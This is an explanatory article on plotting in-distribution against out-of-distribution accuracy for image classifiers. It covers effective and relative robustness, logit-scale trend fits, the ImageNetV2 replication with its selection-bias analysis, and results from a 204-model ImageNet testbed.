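# Separating robustness gains from accuracy gains with plots of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy

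## What the plot shows and three ways to read it

Researchers usually test a machine-learning model on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. The share it classifies correctly is its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Once the model is in use, the data often change. For example, photographs may come from another camera, tissue slides from another hospital, or satellite images from a later year. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on test data for the same task that come from a different source or from changed conditions. A distribution shift is called natural if the new examples are real and unmodified, and synthetic if someone has added noise, blur or an attack to existing examples.

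OOD accuracy is usually lower than ID accuracy, and much research tries to raise it. It can rise because a model has become better at the task in general and makes fewer mistakes on every kind of data, or because the model loses less accuracy than other models do when the data change. Only the second is a gain in robustness. A scatter plot of many models, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, helps tell the two apart.

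### How the plot is made

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a set of models on data from one source, varying the architecture (the layout of the network), the amount of training data, the random seed and the optimisation method. They tested every model on two test sets, one from the training source and one from elsewhere, and plotted each model as one point. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) instead collected already trained models for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Those models classify photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Later papers adopted the 2020 paper's definitions.

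The comparison is fair only if both test sets test the same task. ObjectNet, a test set of objects in varied scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues computed the matching ID accuracy on those 113 classes alone. They also preferred shifted test sets whose labels people had checked. Without that check, a low score on the shifted set might reflect wrong labels, which would lower even an ideal classifier's accuracy.

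Each accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images. For a model that classifies 75% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±0.8 percentage points on a test set of 10,000 images, but about ±2.5 points on a set of 1,109, the size of one of the video test sets that Taori and colleagues used. Both papers draw such intervals around their points. The intervals account for the choice of test images but not for how accuracy might change if the same model were trained again.

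The plot has two reference lines. The first is the diagonal, y = x, where ID and OOD accuracy are equal. Nearly all points lie below it. The second is the baseline trend, a curve fitted to ordinary models, meaning those not designed to be robust. On many datasets, ordinary models lie close to this curve, for reasons covered in a later section, so you can predict a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

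### Why the axes are stretched

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which makes it awkward to fit with a straight line. Suppose one ordinary model scores 60% on the ID test set and 47% on the OOD test set, and another scores 80% and 69%. A straight line through these two points on plain axes has a slope of 1.1. It predicts negative OOD accuracy for any model below about 17% ID accuracy, and only 91% OOD accuracy for a model with 100% ID accuracy.

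The usual remedy is to transform both accuracies before fitting. Logit scaling replaces an accuracy p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Probit scaling uses the standard normal distribution instead. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

Both transformations map 50% to zero and stretch both ends of the range without limit. On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 95% is longer (0.75 units) than the step from 50% to 60% (0.41 units). This fits the intuition that halving a good model's errors is a greater achievement than adding a few points to a mediocre model's accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that either transformation made the trends in their plots substantially more precise.

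A straight line on logit axes becomes a gentle curve on plain ones. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where x is the ID accuracy, β(x) the predicted OOD accuracy, w the slope, b the intercept, and expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) the function that undoes the logit. Ordinary linear regression on the transformed accuracies gives w and b. Taori and colleagues call the same procedure a log-linear fit.

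### Three readings

The simplest quantity to read off the plot is the accuracy gap, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, or the vertical distance from a point up to the diagonal. Taori and colleagues open their argument with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but B loses 14 points under the shift and A loses only 5, so it seems natural to call A more robust.

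The gap improves on the bare OOD score, but it is also flawed because it changes along the baseline trend. Models at the top of the range have less room for a gap. If a model makes twice as many errors on the shifted data, its gap is one point at 99% ID accuracy and twenty points at 80%. At the other end, a classifier that guesses uniformly at random among the classes has almost no gap, since it is about equally inaccurate on both datasets.

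Measures based on the distance from the diagonal have the same problems. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, trained 40 models to recognise spoken commands, first on clean recordings and then on noisy ones. To compute their robustness score R, they measured each model's perpendicular distance to the diagonal, d = |x − y| / √2, which is the accuracy gap rescaled by a constant. They divided the distance before the change of training data by the distance after it, averaged this ratio over the models, and subtracted one. For models trained with environmental noise and tested on recordings from a different speech corpus, R was 30.41, while the score for overall accuracy was slightly negative (−0.06). The models had moved closer to the diagonal while becoming slightly less accurate. R also becomes very large when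 even one model lands almost exactly on the diagonal, so the 30.41 may exaggerate the improvement.

Effective robustness measures height from the baseline trend instead of from the diagonal. With acc1 for accuracy on the standard test set and acc2 for accuracy on the shifted one, Taori and colleagues define it for a model f as

ρ(f) = acc2(f) − β(acc1(f))

A model on the trend has ρ = 0, however large its gap. A positive ρ means the model does better on the shifted data than ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. In practice, ordinary models have ρ values slightly above or below zero. For ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet, the same paper lists a ρ of −0.87 points for a standard Wide ResNet-101 and 1.01 points for GoogLeNet, an early network.

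A high ρ does not make a model good. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) stresses that a model can sit well above the line and still have low OOD accuracy in absolute terms. This matters when someone changes a model in order to make it robust, because the change may cost accuracy on both test sets and still lift the model above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness. If f′ is the model after the change and f the model before it, then

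τ(f′) = acc2(f′) − acc2(f)

The value τ is the number of percentage points that a change adds to a model's OOD accuracy, while ρ is the model's OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. "Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" argues that a useful change needs both values to be positive. If ρ is positive and τ is negative, the untreated model would have been more accurate on the shifted data. Some adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them, showed this pattern on video frames. If τ is positive and ρ is zero, the change has raised OOD accuracy, but a larger ordinary network with the same ID accuracy would have done as well.

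The two quantities fit together. Since OOD accuracy equals β(acc1) + ρ by definition, the effect of a change splits into two parts:

τ(f′) = [β(acc1(f′)) − β(acc1(f))] + [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)]

The first bracket is the accuracy gain, the OOD improvement that comes with better ID accuracy as a model moves along the trend. The second is the robustness gain, which is movement away from the trend.

### A worked example

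Take the two ordinary models from above, 60% → 47% and 80% → 69%. On the logit scale their coordinates are (0.405, −0.120) and (1.386, 0.800). The line through them has a slope of 0.920 / 0.981 = 0.938 and an intercept of −0.501. (A real trend would need many more models. Two are enough to fix a line for the arithmetic.)

An ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy has a logit of 2.197. The line gives an OOD logit of 0.938 × 2.197 − 0.501 = 1.561, which expit converts to 82.6% accuracy. If the model's OOD accuracy is exactly 82.6%, its gap is 7.4 points and its ρ is zero.

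A model altered to make it more robust scores 75% on the ID test set and 66% on the OOD test set, a gap of 9 points. An ordinary model at 75% would score 63.0% on the line, so the altered model's ρ is 3.0 points. The ordinary 90% model is more robust if judged by the gap, but the altered model is more robust if judged by ρ. The gap is misleading here because it narrows at high ID accuracy even for models with ρ = 0. On this line, it is widest, at 13 points, for models slightly above 60% ID accuracy, then falls to 11 points at 80%, 7.4 at 90%, 4.4 at 95% and 1.2 at 99%.

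Finding τ also requires knowing which model was altered. Suppose it was the ordinary 80% model, and that a different alteration of the same model reaches 82% and 74%.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the trend | Accuracy gap | ρ | τ relative to the 80% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 80% | 80 | 69 | 69.0 | 11.0 | 0 | – |
| Ordinary, 90% | 90 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 7.4 | 0 | +13.6 |
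| Altered, 75% | 75 | 66 | 63.0 | 9.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Altered, 82% | 82 | 74 | 71.5 | 8.0 | +2.5 | +5.0 |

The alteration that ends at 75% has the highest ρ in the table, but it is not worth having. Along the trend, its lower ID accuracy would mean a loss of 6 points on the shifted data, and it recovers only 3 of them. The alteration that ends at 82% passes both tests. It gains 5 points on the shifted data, and its higher ID accuracy accounts for about half of that gain.

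The gap and ρ can rank models in the same order. If the two hypothetical models from Taori and colleagues were on this plot, A would have a ρ of 6.0 and B a ρ of −6.6, which matches their ranking by gap. The two measures always agree for models with equal ID accuracy, because β is the same for each model and only their OOD scores affect the ranking.

Comparing ρ between models of very different accuracy can be misleading, because the line is defined on the logit scale but ρ is a difference in percentage points. Near 100% accuracy, the same logit distance above the line corresponds to fewer points. The altered 75% model sits 0.13 logit units above the line. The same distance would give a ρ of 1.8 points at 90% ID accuracy and only 0.3 at 99%.

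The choice of reading can reverse the sign of a result, as it did in Ponnock's *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026). Ponnock trained small image networks to copy another network's attention maps, which determine which parts of an image it combines with which. The paper uses "effective robustness" to mean the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, and warns readers that this conflicts with the older definition. Across fifteen training runs, this ratio had a correlation of +0.98 with the length of training. When Ponnock recomputed the result as height above a fitted trend, the correlation became negative. The longer-trained networks had gained OOD accuracy, but less than the trend predicted from their ID gains. In the worked example, too, the ratio rises along the trend, from 0.78 at 60% ID accuracy to 0.92 at 90%, with no change in ρ. The recalculation doesn't change the paper's main conclusions,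 because they rest on comparisons at equal or nearly equal ID accuracy, where the two definitions rank models in the same order.

### What effective robustness assumes

The value of ρ depends on which models are chosen to set the baseline. Taori and colleagues used only networks trained on the standard ImageNet training set without any special measure for robustness. If they had included the robust models, the line would have risen towards those models and their ρ would have shrunk. Which models count as ordinary differs from field to field. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) draws the same plot for language models, with the F1 score (the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) in place of accuracy. It fits its trend to fully fine-tuned models, which have had all their parameters trained further on the task.

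The choice of baseline can change the correlation substantially. In Ponnock's recalculation, it was −0.56 with all 24 final models as the baseline and −0.85 with only the conventionally trained networks. The correlation was negative with every usable baseline, but Ponnock acknowledges that 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too few and too similar to establish a trend. Good baselines also take a lot of work to build. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) published with the Taori paper, one reviewer called a predictor built on hundreds of models "rather cumbersome". The same reviewer pointed out that τ has a baseline problem too, because when the robustness intervention is a whole new architecture, there is no obvious earlier model whose accuracy can be subtracted.

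The trend must also fit over the whole range where it is used. In the worked example, a straight line on plain axes through the two ordinary models predicts 80.0% at 90% ID accuracy, while the logit line predicts 82.6%. Measured against the plain line, an ordinary model with 90% ID accuracy would have a ρ of 2.6, almost as high as the altered model's. The choice between logit and probit matters far less, since a probit line through the same two points predicts 82.2%.

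Sometimes a single line doesn't fit the points. ImageNet-A consists of images that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than that network score near chance on it, and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues fitted two line segments that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper asked what users should do when a future dataset breaks the pattern in another way, and the paper has no general rule for this. Another reviewer thought it reasonable to expect researchers to look at their data before fitting, and added that a bad fit may be a sign of an interesting new test set. That is a fair answer for a researcher who looks at the plot, but it is less help to someone who sees only a ρ in a results table. When the points form a cloud, as they do for the tumour images of Camelyon17, subtracting a fitted value still gives a number, but that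 number means very little.

The remaining assumption is that the horizontal axis measures in-distribution accuracy, which is true only for models trained solely on data from the same source as the ID test set. Many models now learn from other data first. *Accuracy on the Line* still uses the label for the data of the task at hand, but concedes that the earlier training changes what the term means. This matters because a model can gain ρ by doing worse on the ID test set. Suppose the ordinary model with 80% ID and 69% OOD accuracy had learned from a different collection of photographs, and for that reason scored only 75% on this ID test set, with its OOD accuracy still at 69%. Its point would move to the left, the trend would predict 63.0%, and ρ would be about 6 points, even though the model gave no more correct answers on the shifted data.

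Shi and colleagues found this effect in real models. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and the group that looked more robust was in each case the one whose training data did not match the ID test set. Their remedy is to use an ID test set for each training source and to predict OOD accuracy from both scores at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

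Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, and ρ is again the measured OOD accuracy minus β. The trend line becomes a plane in three dimensions. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues had to train more models on mixtures of the two datasets, so that the points would spread across it and not just along two lines in it.

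## A second ImageNet test set: why models fall below the diagonal

By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing image classifiers on the same two public test sets, those of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Anyone who tries many designs and keeps the ones that score best on a fixed test set will end up with some that only suit those images. The published accuracies might therefore have been too high, and nobody knew by how much.

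*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) looked for this over-tuning by collecting a new CIFAR-10 test set, CIFAR-10.1, according to the original recipe. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) added more models and did the same for ImageNet, creating ImageNetV2.

### What over-tuning would look like

Call the original test set S and the source it came from D, and call the new test set S′ and its source D′. If A stands for a model's accuracy, the accuracy gap splits into three parts:

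A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of over-tuning, found by comparing accuracy on the heavily reused test images with accuracy on new images from the same source. The second is the effect of distribution shift. The third is random sampling error, which is too small to matter much with 10,000 images in the new test set.

Comparing the gaps of many models can help distinguish over-tuning from distribution shift, which a single model's gap cannot do. Newer models come after more rounds of tuning than older ones, so over-tuning should inflate their scores the most. If over-tuning caused the gap, the trend on the plot would flatten towards the right, with each extra point of accuracy on the old test set bringing a smaller gain on the new one.

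### How the new test sets were built

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under keywords. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and drew about 2,000 new images from the 25 most common keywords of each class, in nearly the original proportions. The proportions matter because the class names don't fully convey what the classes contain. For example, the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One author selected images using the instructions given to the original student labelers, and another checked the selection. The researchers ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

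ImageNetV2 began with 208,145 candidate photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, mostly from the year after ImageNet's collection ended. Sorting the search results by upload date avoided Flickr's relevance ranking, which might itself use a model trained on ImageNet and so favour photographs that such models recognise. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency.

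The grids also contained images from the original test set (strictly, ImageNet's validation set, on which most papers report accuracy), so Recht and colleagues could estimate how often the same workers accepted the old images. To try to make the two test sets equally difficult, they drew ten new images for each class, with selection frequencies that followed the distribution of the old ones.

### Large drops and a straight line

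Every model lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, PNASNet, the best model on the old test set, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

The rankings hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both ImageNet test sets, and PNASNet slipped from first to third. Straight lines on plain axes fit the points well:

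- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points (95% confidence interval for the slope: 1.63 to 1.76)
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points (1.07 to 1.19)

Both slopes are above 1, whereas over-tuning would flatten the trend. Recht and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was the main cause of the drops. They left open one other possibility, that over-tuning might add about the same amount to every model's drop, which would lower the whole line without flattening it.

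The slopes are weaker evidence of growing robustness than they look. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% on the old test set to 4.5% on the new one, while the error rate of a much older kind of model nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. On probit axes, a line through these two models has a slope of 1.00, and a line through AlexNet and PNASNet has a slope of 0.94. This is only a rough check, with two points per line, but it suggests that the newer models have smaller gaps mostly because accuracy has less room to vary near 100%.

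Recht and colleagues also sketched how a small shift could produce such a tidy line. Give every image a difficulty d, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and give every model a skill s. If the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − d), its accuracy on the whole test set is

A = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The probit of A is then a linear function of skill on both test sets, so the models form a straight line on probit axes. If the two sets have the same spread of difficulty, the line has a slope of 1, and a higher average difficulty in the new set puts every model below the diagonal without changing their order. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it shows that greater difficulty alone could produce what they saw.

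They found little else that could explain why common networks lose eight points on CIFAR-10. About 800 of the old test images were near-copies of training images, which accounts for at most one point of the drop. Retuning one network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new test set only from 85.3% to 85.8%, and adding half of the new images to the training data helped just as little. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so whatever causes the drop is not easy to see in the images.

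### Changing the selection rule moves every model

How the images were chosen strongly affected accuracy on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One contained images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other contained the ten most-selected images of each class. They removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets by hand.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
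|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks published after AlexNet. On the most-selected images, the average model lies above the diagonal.

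The first row of the table is puzzling because the models did much worse on the ImageNetV2 images than on the old ones, even though the ImageNetV2 images were slightly easier as measured by selection frequency. The old images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment.

### How noisy matching makes a test set harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the accuracy drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of what share of people would select an image. Whether a high estimate is likely to be too high depends on where the image came from.

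An invented example shows the effect. Suppose there are two kinds of image: clear ones, which 90% of workers select, and unclear ones, which 50% select. Clear images make up 80% of the old test set, which has already passed a quality filter, but 20% of the unfiltered Flickr pool. Ten workers judge each image, and the researchers replace old images that got exactly eight votes with Flickr images that also got eight. A clear image has a 19.4% chance of getting eight votes, and an unclear one has a 4.4% chance.

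| | Old test set | Flickr pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with eight votes | 0.80 × 19.4% = 15.5% | 0.20 × 19.4% = 3.9% |
| Unclear, with eight votes | 0.20 × 4.4% = 0.9% | 0.80 × 4.4% = 3.5% |
| Share of eight-vote images that are clear | 95% | 52% |
| Average share of all workers who would select them | 88% | 71% |
| Accuracy of a model that gets 85% of clear and 55% of unclear images right | 83.4% | 70.7% |

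The two groups have identical vote counts, but nearly half of the Flickr group consists of unclear images that happened to get high votes from their ten workers. The model loses almost 13 points, although its accuracy on each kind of image is unchanged. New votes are needed to reveal the problem, because averaging the original votes again would still make the groups look equal.

More workers per image would shrink the bias. Engstrom and colleagues worked out a case in which the true selection frequencies follow Beta distributions (a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1), with Beta(α, β) in the pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in the old test set. After matching with n workers per image, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new set follows the old test set's distribution, as intended, and the rest follows the unfiltered pool's. With α = β = 2, the share that follows the pool's distribution is 29% for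 ten workers and 9% for forty.

They then collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 images, so the new images' small advantage had become a deficit. Higher pay and stricter screening of workers may explain why both figures rose. To rule out these changes as the source of the deficit, Engstrom and colleagues reanalyzed the original study's votes. When they chose images using half the votes and checked them against the other half, the average selection frequency fell from 71% to 69%. When they matched images using votes from five workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

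To see how much of the gap the bias explains, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old test set. The average gap for their models was 11.7 points before the correction. Reweighting with the raw frequencies from the 40 votes reduced it to 5.7, but frequencies estimated from 40 votes are still noisy. A standard correction for this noise, which extrapolates from the effect of leaving out one worker at a time, gave 4.6. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5, about 30% of the original gap. By all three methods, selection explains at least half of the gap.

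The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. A slope of 1 still shows no flattening, but it no longer supports the claim that each point gained on ImageNet brings more than a point on new images. The remaining 3.6 points could come partly from over-tuning that affects all models equally, and partly from further selection effects. Engstrom and colleagues point out that both the original workers and the replication's workers approved the old images, while only the replication's workers approved the new ones.

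### Can people stay on the diagonal?

Selection bias explains why the new images are harder, but not whether a good classifier must lose accuracy on them. Recht and colleagues tested this in a small trial by asking nine graduate students to label the roughly 5% of images in each CIFAR-10 test set that were hardest for models. On average, the students were 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the new images.

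*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a year-long study with five trained labelers. Ordinary ImageNet scoring accepts only one label per image, even if a photograph of a desk also shows a screen and a mouse. To allow for several correct labels, three of the labelers first reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images and marked each as right or wrong. Multi-label accuracy counts any label marked right. All five labelers then trained on other images from the old test set and classified 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order.

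| | Old test set (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Labeler A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Labeler B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Labeler C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Labeler D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Labeler E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

The labelers' high accuracy cannot explain their small gaps. Labeler A was less accurate than AdvProp and FixRes on the old test set but lost only 0.8 points on the new one. Memory is also an unlikely explanation. Labelers A, B and C had seen the images during the review, at least six months earlier, but D and E had not, and the gaps for D and E were just as small.

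One limit of the study is that all five labelers were also authors of the paper. Another is that, with 1,000 images per test set, each person's gap is uncertain by about two points either way. Having five people label the same images does not remove that uncertainty. The data are consistent with a true human gap of one or two points, but not with one as large as the models'.

Later work examined how much of the models' drop comes from images with several valid labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2 and found two labels on 23.85% of the images and more than two on another 24.03%. Shankar and colleagues had found more than one label on only 18.2% of the old test images, but they counted only labels that some model had predicted, so their figure is hard to compare with the newer ones. *The Impact of the Single-Label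 Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) counted labels in both test sets and attributes a substantial part of the drop to the larger number of multi-label images in ImageNetV2. That is compatible with the human study, where the models' gaps shrank under multi-label scoring but did not disappear. The label correction and the selection correction can't simply be added, since the same image may be both unclear to workers and open to several labels.

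### When the diagonal is a fair target

On ImageNetV2, a model's distance below the diagonal reflects both harder images and the model's fragility. The selection process made the images harder, and models lose accuracy on them while trained people lose little or none. Both findings can hold if careful study overcomes the extra difficulty. A crowd worker skimming a grid of 48 pictures may miss a small or half-hidden object, and so may a network, but a labeler with reference images and no time limit finds it.

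A model's distance from the diagonal is not enough to judge its robustness. The same models lie above the diagonal when the new test set contains only the images that annotators selected most often, but this doesn't make them robust. The diagonal is a fair target if the two test sets are equally difficult, or if some classifier, human or machine, is known to do equally well on both. ImageNetV2 meets the second condition, to within a percentage point or two, when scored by multi-label accuracy. It may not meet it under ordinary scoring, because even a classifier that recognised every object would have to guess which of several valid labels the dataset uses. That classifier would fall below the diagonal if the new set had more images with several valid labels.

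For most other shifts, nobody has measured human accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. If a second hospital's tissue slides are blurred, a pathologist might lose accuracy on them too, and a model's distance from the diagonal would overstate its fragility. Effective robustness avoids part of this problem because it compares models tested on the same images. Taori and colleagues measured it for 204 ImageNet models.

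## 204 ImageNet models: which training methods rise above the trend

Other research groups had already trained most of the 204 networks. Taori and colleagues sorted them into three groups:

- 88 standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no special attention to robustness
- 86 models with a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, altered training images or a modified architecture
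- 30 models trained on far more data, including a billion Instagram photographs and JFT-300M, a Google-internal collection of 300 million images

The paper's main text gives 78 standard models, which would bring the total to 194, but the full list in the appendix labels 88 as standard, which brings it to 204. Some of the sorting is debatable, and it matters because only the standard models determine the trend. Networks trained with AutoAugment, which searches for useful combinations of image edits, count as standard, while those trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, count as interventions.

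None of the networks is newer than 2020. Taori and colleagues published the testbed's code, and adding another network takes only a few lines.

Each model faced up to 213 test conditions. Most are synthetic, because the testbed includes 38 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, fog and pixelation, at five strengths each. The natural shifts number only seven:

- Four dataset shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single "anchor" frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust
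- Two consistency shifts, from the anchor frames to neighbouring frames of the same videos
- One adversarially filtered test set, ImageNet-A

For each shift, Taori and colleagues fitted the trend on logit axes. They refitted it 1,000 times, each time on models drawn at random with replacement, and shaded the band that held 95% of the resulting lines. The band shows how much the trend depends on which models are in the sample.

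The line fits ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, where R² is the share of variation the line accounts for). It also fits ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames well (0.95 each). The YTBB-Robust anchor frames scatter more (0.83), probably because their categories match ImageNet's poorly and the test set has only 2,530 images.

### Extra data helps on ImageNetV2, but not reliably

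Among the models that are more accurate than a standard ResNet-50 (76%), every one with a ρ above 1 point on ImageNetV2 learned from extra data. A selection from the appendix shows how uneven the benefit is:

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | 76.2 | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) | 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 1.59 |
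| EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent | 300 million images (JFT-300M) | 88.3 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million images (JFT-300M) | 79.2 | −0.23 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3 | Full ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 84.8 | −1.35 |
| EfficientNet-B6 with AdvProp | None | 84.8 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 trained on motion blur | None | 67.5 | 1.49 |
| GoogLeNet (standard) | None | 69.8 | 1.01 |

Two networks trained on the same 300 million images fall on opposite sides of the trend, as do two trained on enlarged versions of ImageNet. Gains above the trend are also small. At NoisyStudent's ID accuracy, the trend predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and the model's actual drop is 7.5, so its ρ is 1.1. GoogLeNet has almost the same ρ with no intervention, which is a reason to be careful with values near 1.

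The model with the highest ρ, a ResNet-152 trained with extra data, is probably no more accurate on the new images than an ordinary ResNet-152. The ordinary version, in the same list, has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.3% and a ρ of 0.27. The version with extra data has a ρ 1.8 points higher, but its ID accuracy is 2.1 points lower. With the slope of 1.11 that Recht and colleagues measured on ImageNetV2, that difference in ID accuracy predicts a drop of about 2.4 points on the new images, so the estimated τ is slightly negative. The Instagram ResNeXt-101 is better evidence that extra data helps. It has higher ID accuracy and higher ρ than the standard network of the same design (79.3%, ρ = −0.34). The same estimate gives it a τ of almost 6 points, about two thirds of which comes from the gain in ID accuracy.

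The ResNet-50 trained on blurred images is the opposite case. Its ρ of 1.49 would put it among the best models in the table, but its accuracy is lower than the matching baseline's by almost 9 points in distribution and roughly 8 points on ImageNetV2.

To investigate why extra data helps some models and not others, Taori and colleagues shrank the standard training set. They trained some networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed, but the models stayed on the trend. Random subsets resemble the original collection, so this result fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity. It doesn't prove it, because extra data might start to help only once a training set is larger than ImageNet's. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper called the general finding about extra data "somewhat shallow", and noted that researchers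 in domain generalization (training on several sources to work on an unseen one) had found much the same.

Another reviewer thought ImageNetV2 was the wrong lead example and suggested ObjectNet instead, because Engstrom and colleagues had just traced most of ImageNetV2's accuracy gap to the way its images were selected. The reviewer softened this view after seeing that trained people do equally well on both ImageNet test sets. The choice of example affects the size of the gap more than it affects ρ, because a harder set of images also lowers the baseline trend. Results on the other dataset shifts are broadly similar. Among ResNet-50 variants, only some of the models trained with extra data had consistently positive ρ and τ.

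Some models were exceptions on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a ρ of 5.4 and a τ of 6.3 there, and one trained on Gaussian noise had a ρ of 3.6 and a τ of 4.0. These gains would be large and useful if they held on other datasets, but the JPEG-trained network had a ρ of −0.21 on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

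### How adversarial training can raise ρ and lower accuracy

For the consistency tests, the horizontal axis instead shows accuracy on the anchor frames, and the vertical axis shows accuracy when a model must also classify the anchor's neighbours correctly. A mistake on any of up to 20 similar-looking frames counts as a failure.

Adversarially trained networks lie well above the trend on the video tests, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because they are trained to give the same answer when pixels change slightly, as they do between consecutive video frames. Yet among ResNet-50 models, the average τ is −8.5 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust.

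The figures of 6.7 and −8.5 come from different sets of models. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50s alone, the average ρ on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is 4.3. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the trend, τ splits into an accuracy loss and a robustness gain:

−8.5 = −12.8 + 4.3

Adversarial training lowered the networks' accuracy on the anchor frames so much that the trend predicts a loss of almost 13 points. Their greater consistency offset about 4 of those points. On YTBB-Robust, the predicted loss is 4.6 points, and greater consistency offset 3.9 of them.

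Among the models trained on extra data, only NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with a substantial ρ on both tests (2.4 and 7.4). It uses self-training, in which one network labels extra images and another learns from those labels.

### The bend in ImageNet-A

The two-part trend on ImageNet-A bends sharply. Models to the left of the bend score close to 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among ImageNet-A's 200 classes. To the right, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

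The bend is at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 whose mistakes make up the test set. Weaker networks tend to fail on the same images, so their scores are similar. A slightly better network can correctly classify many images that the ResNet-50 only just missed, so scores rise quickly past the bend.

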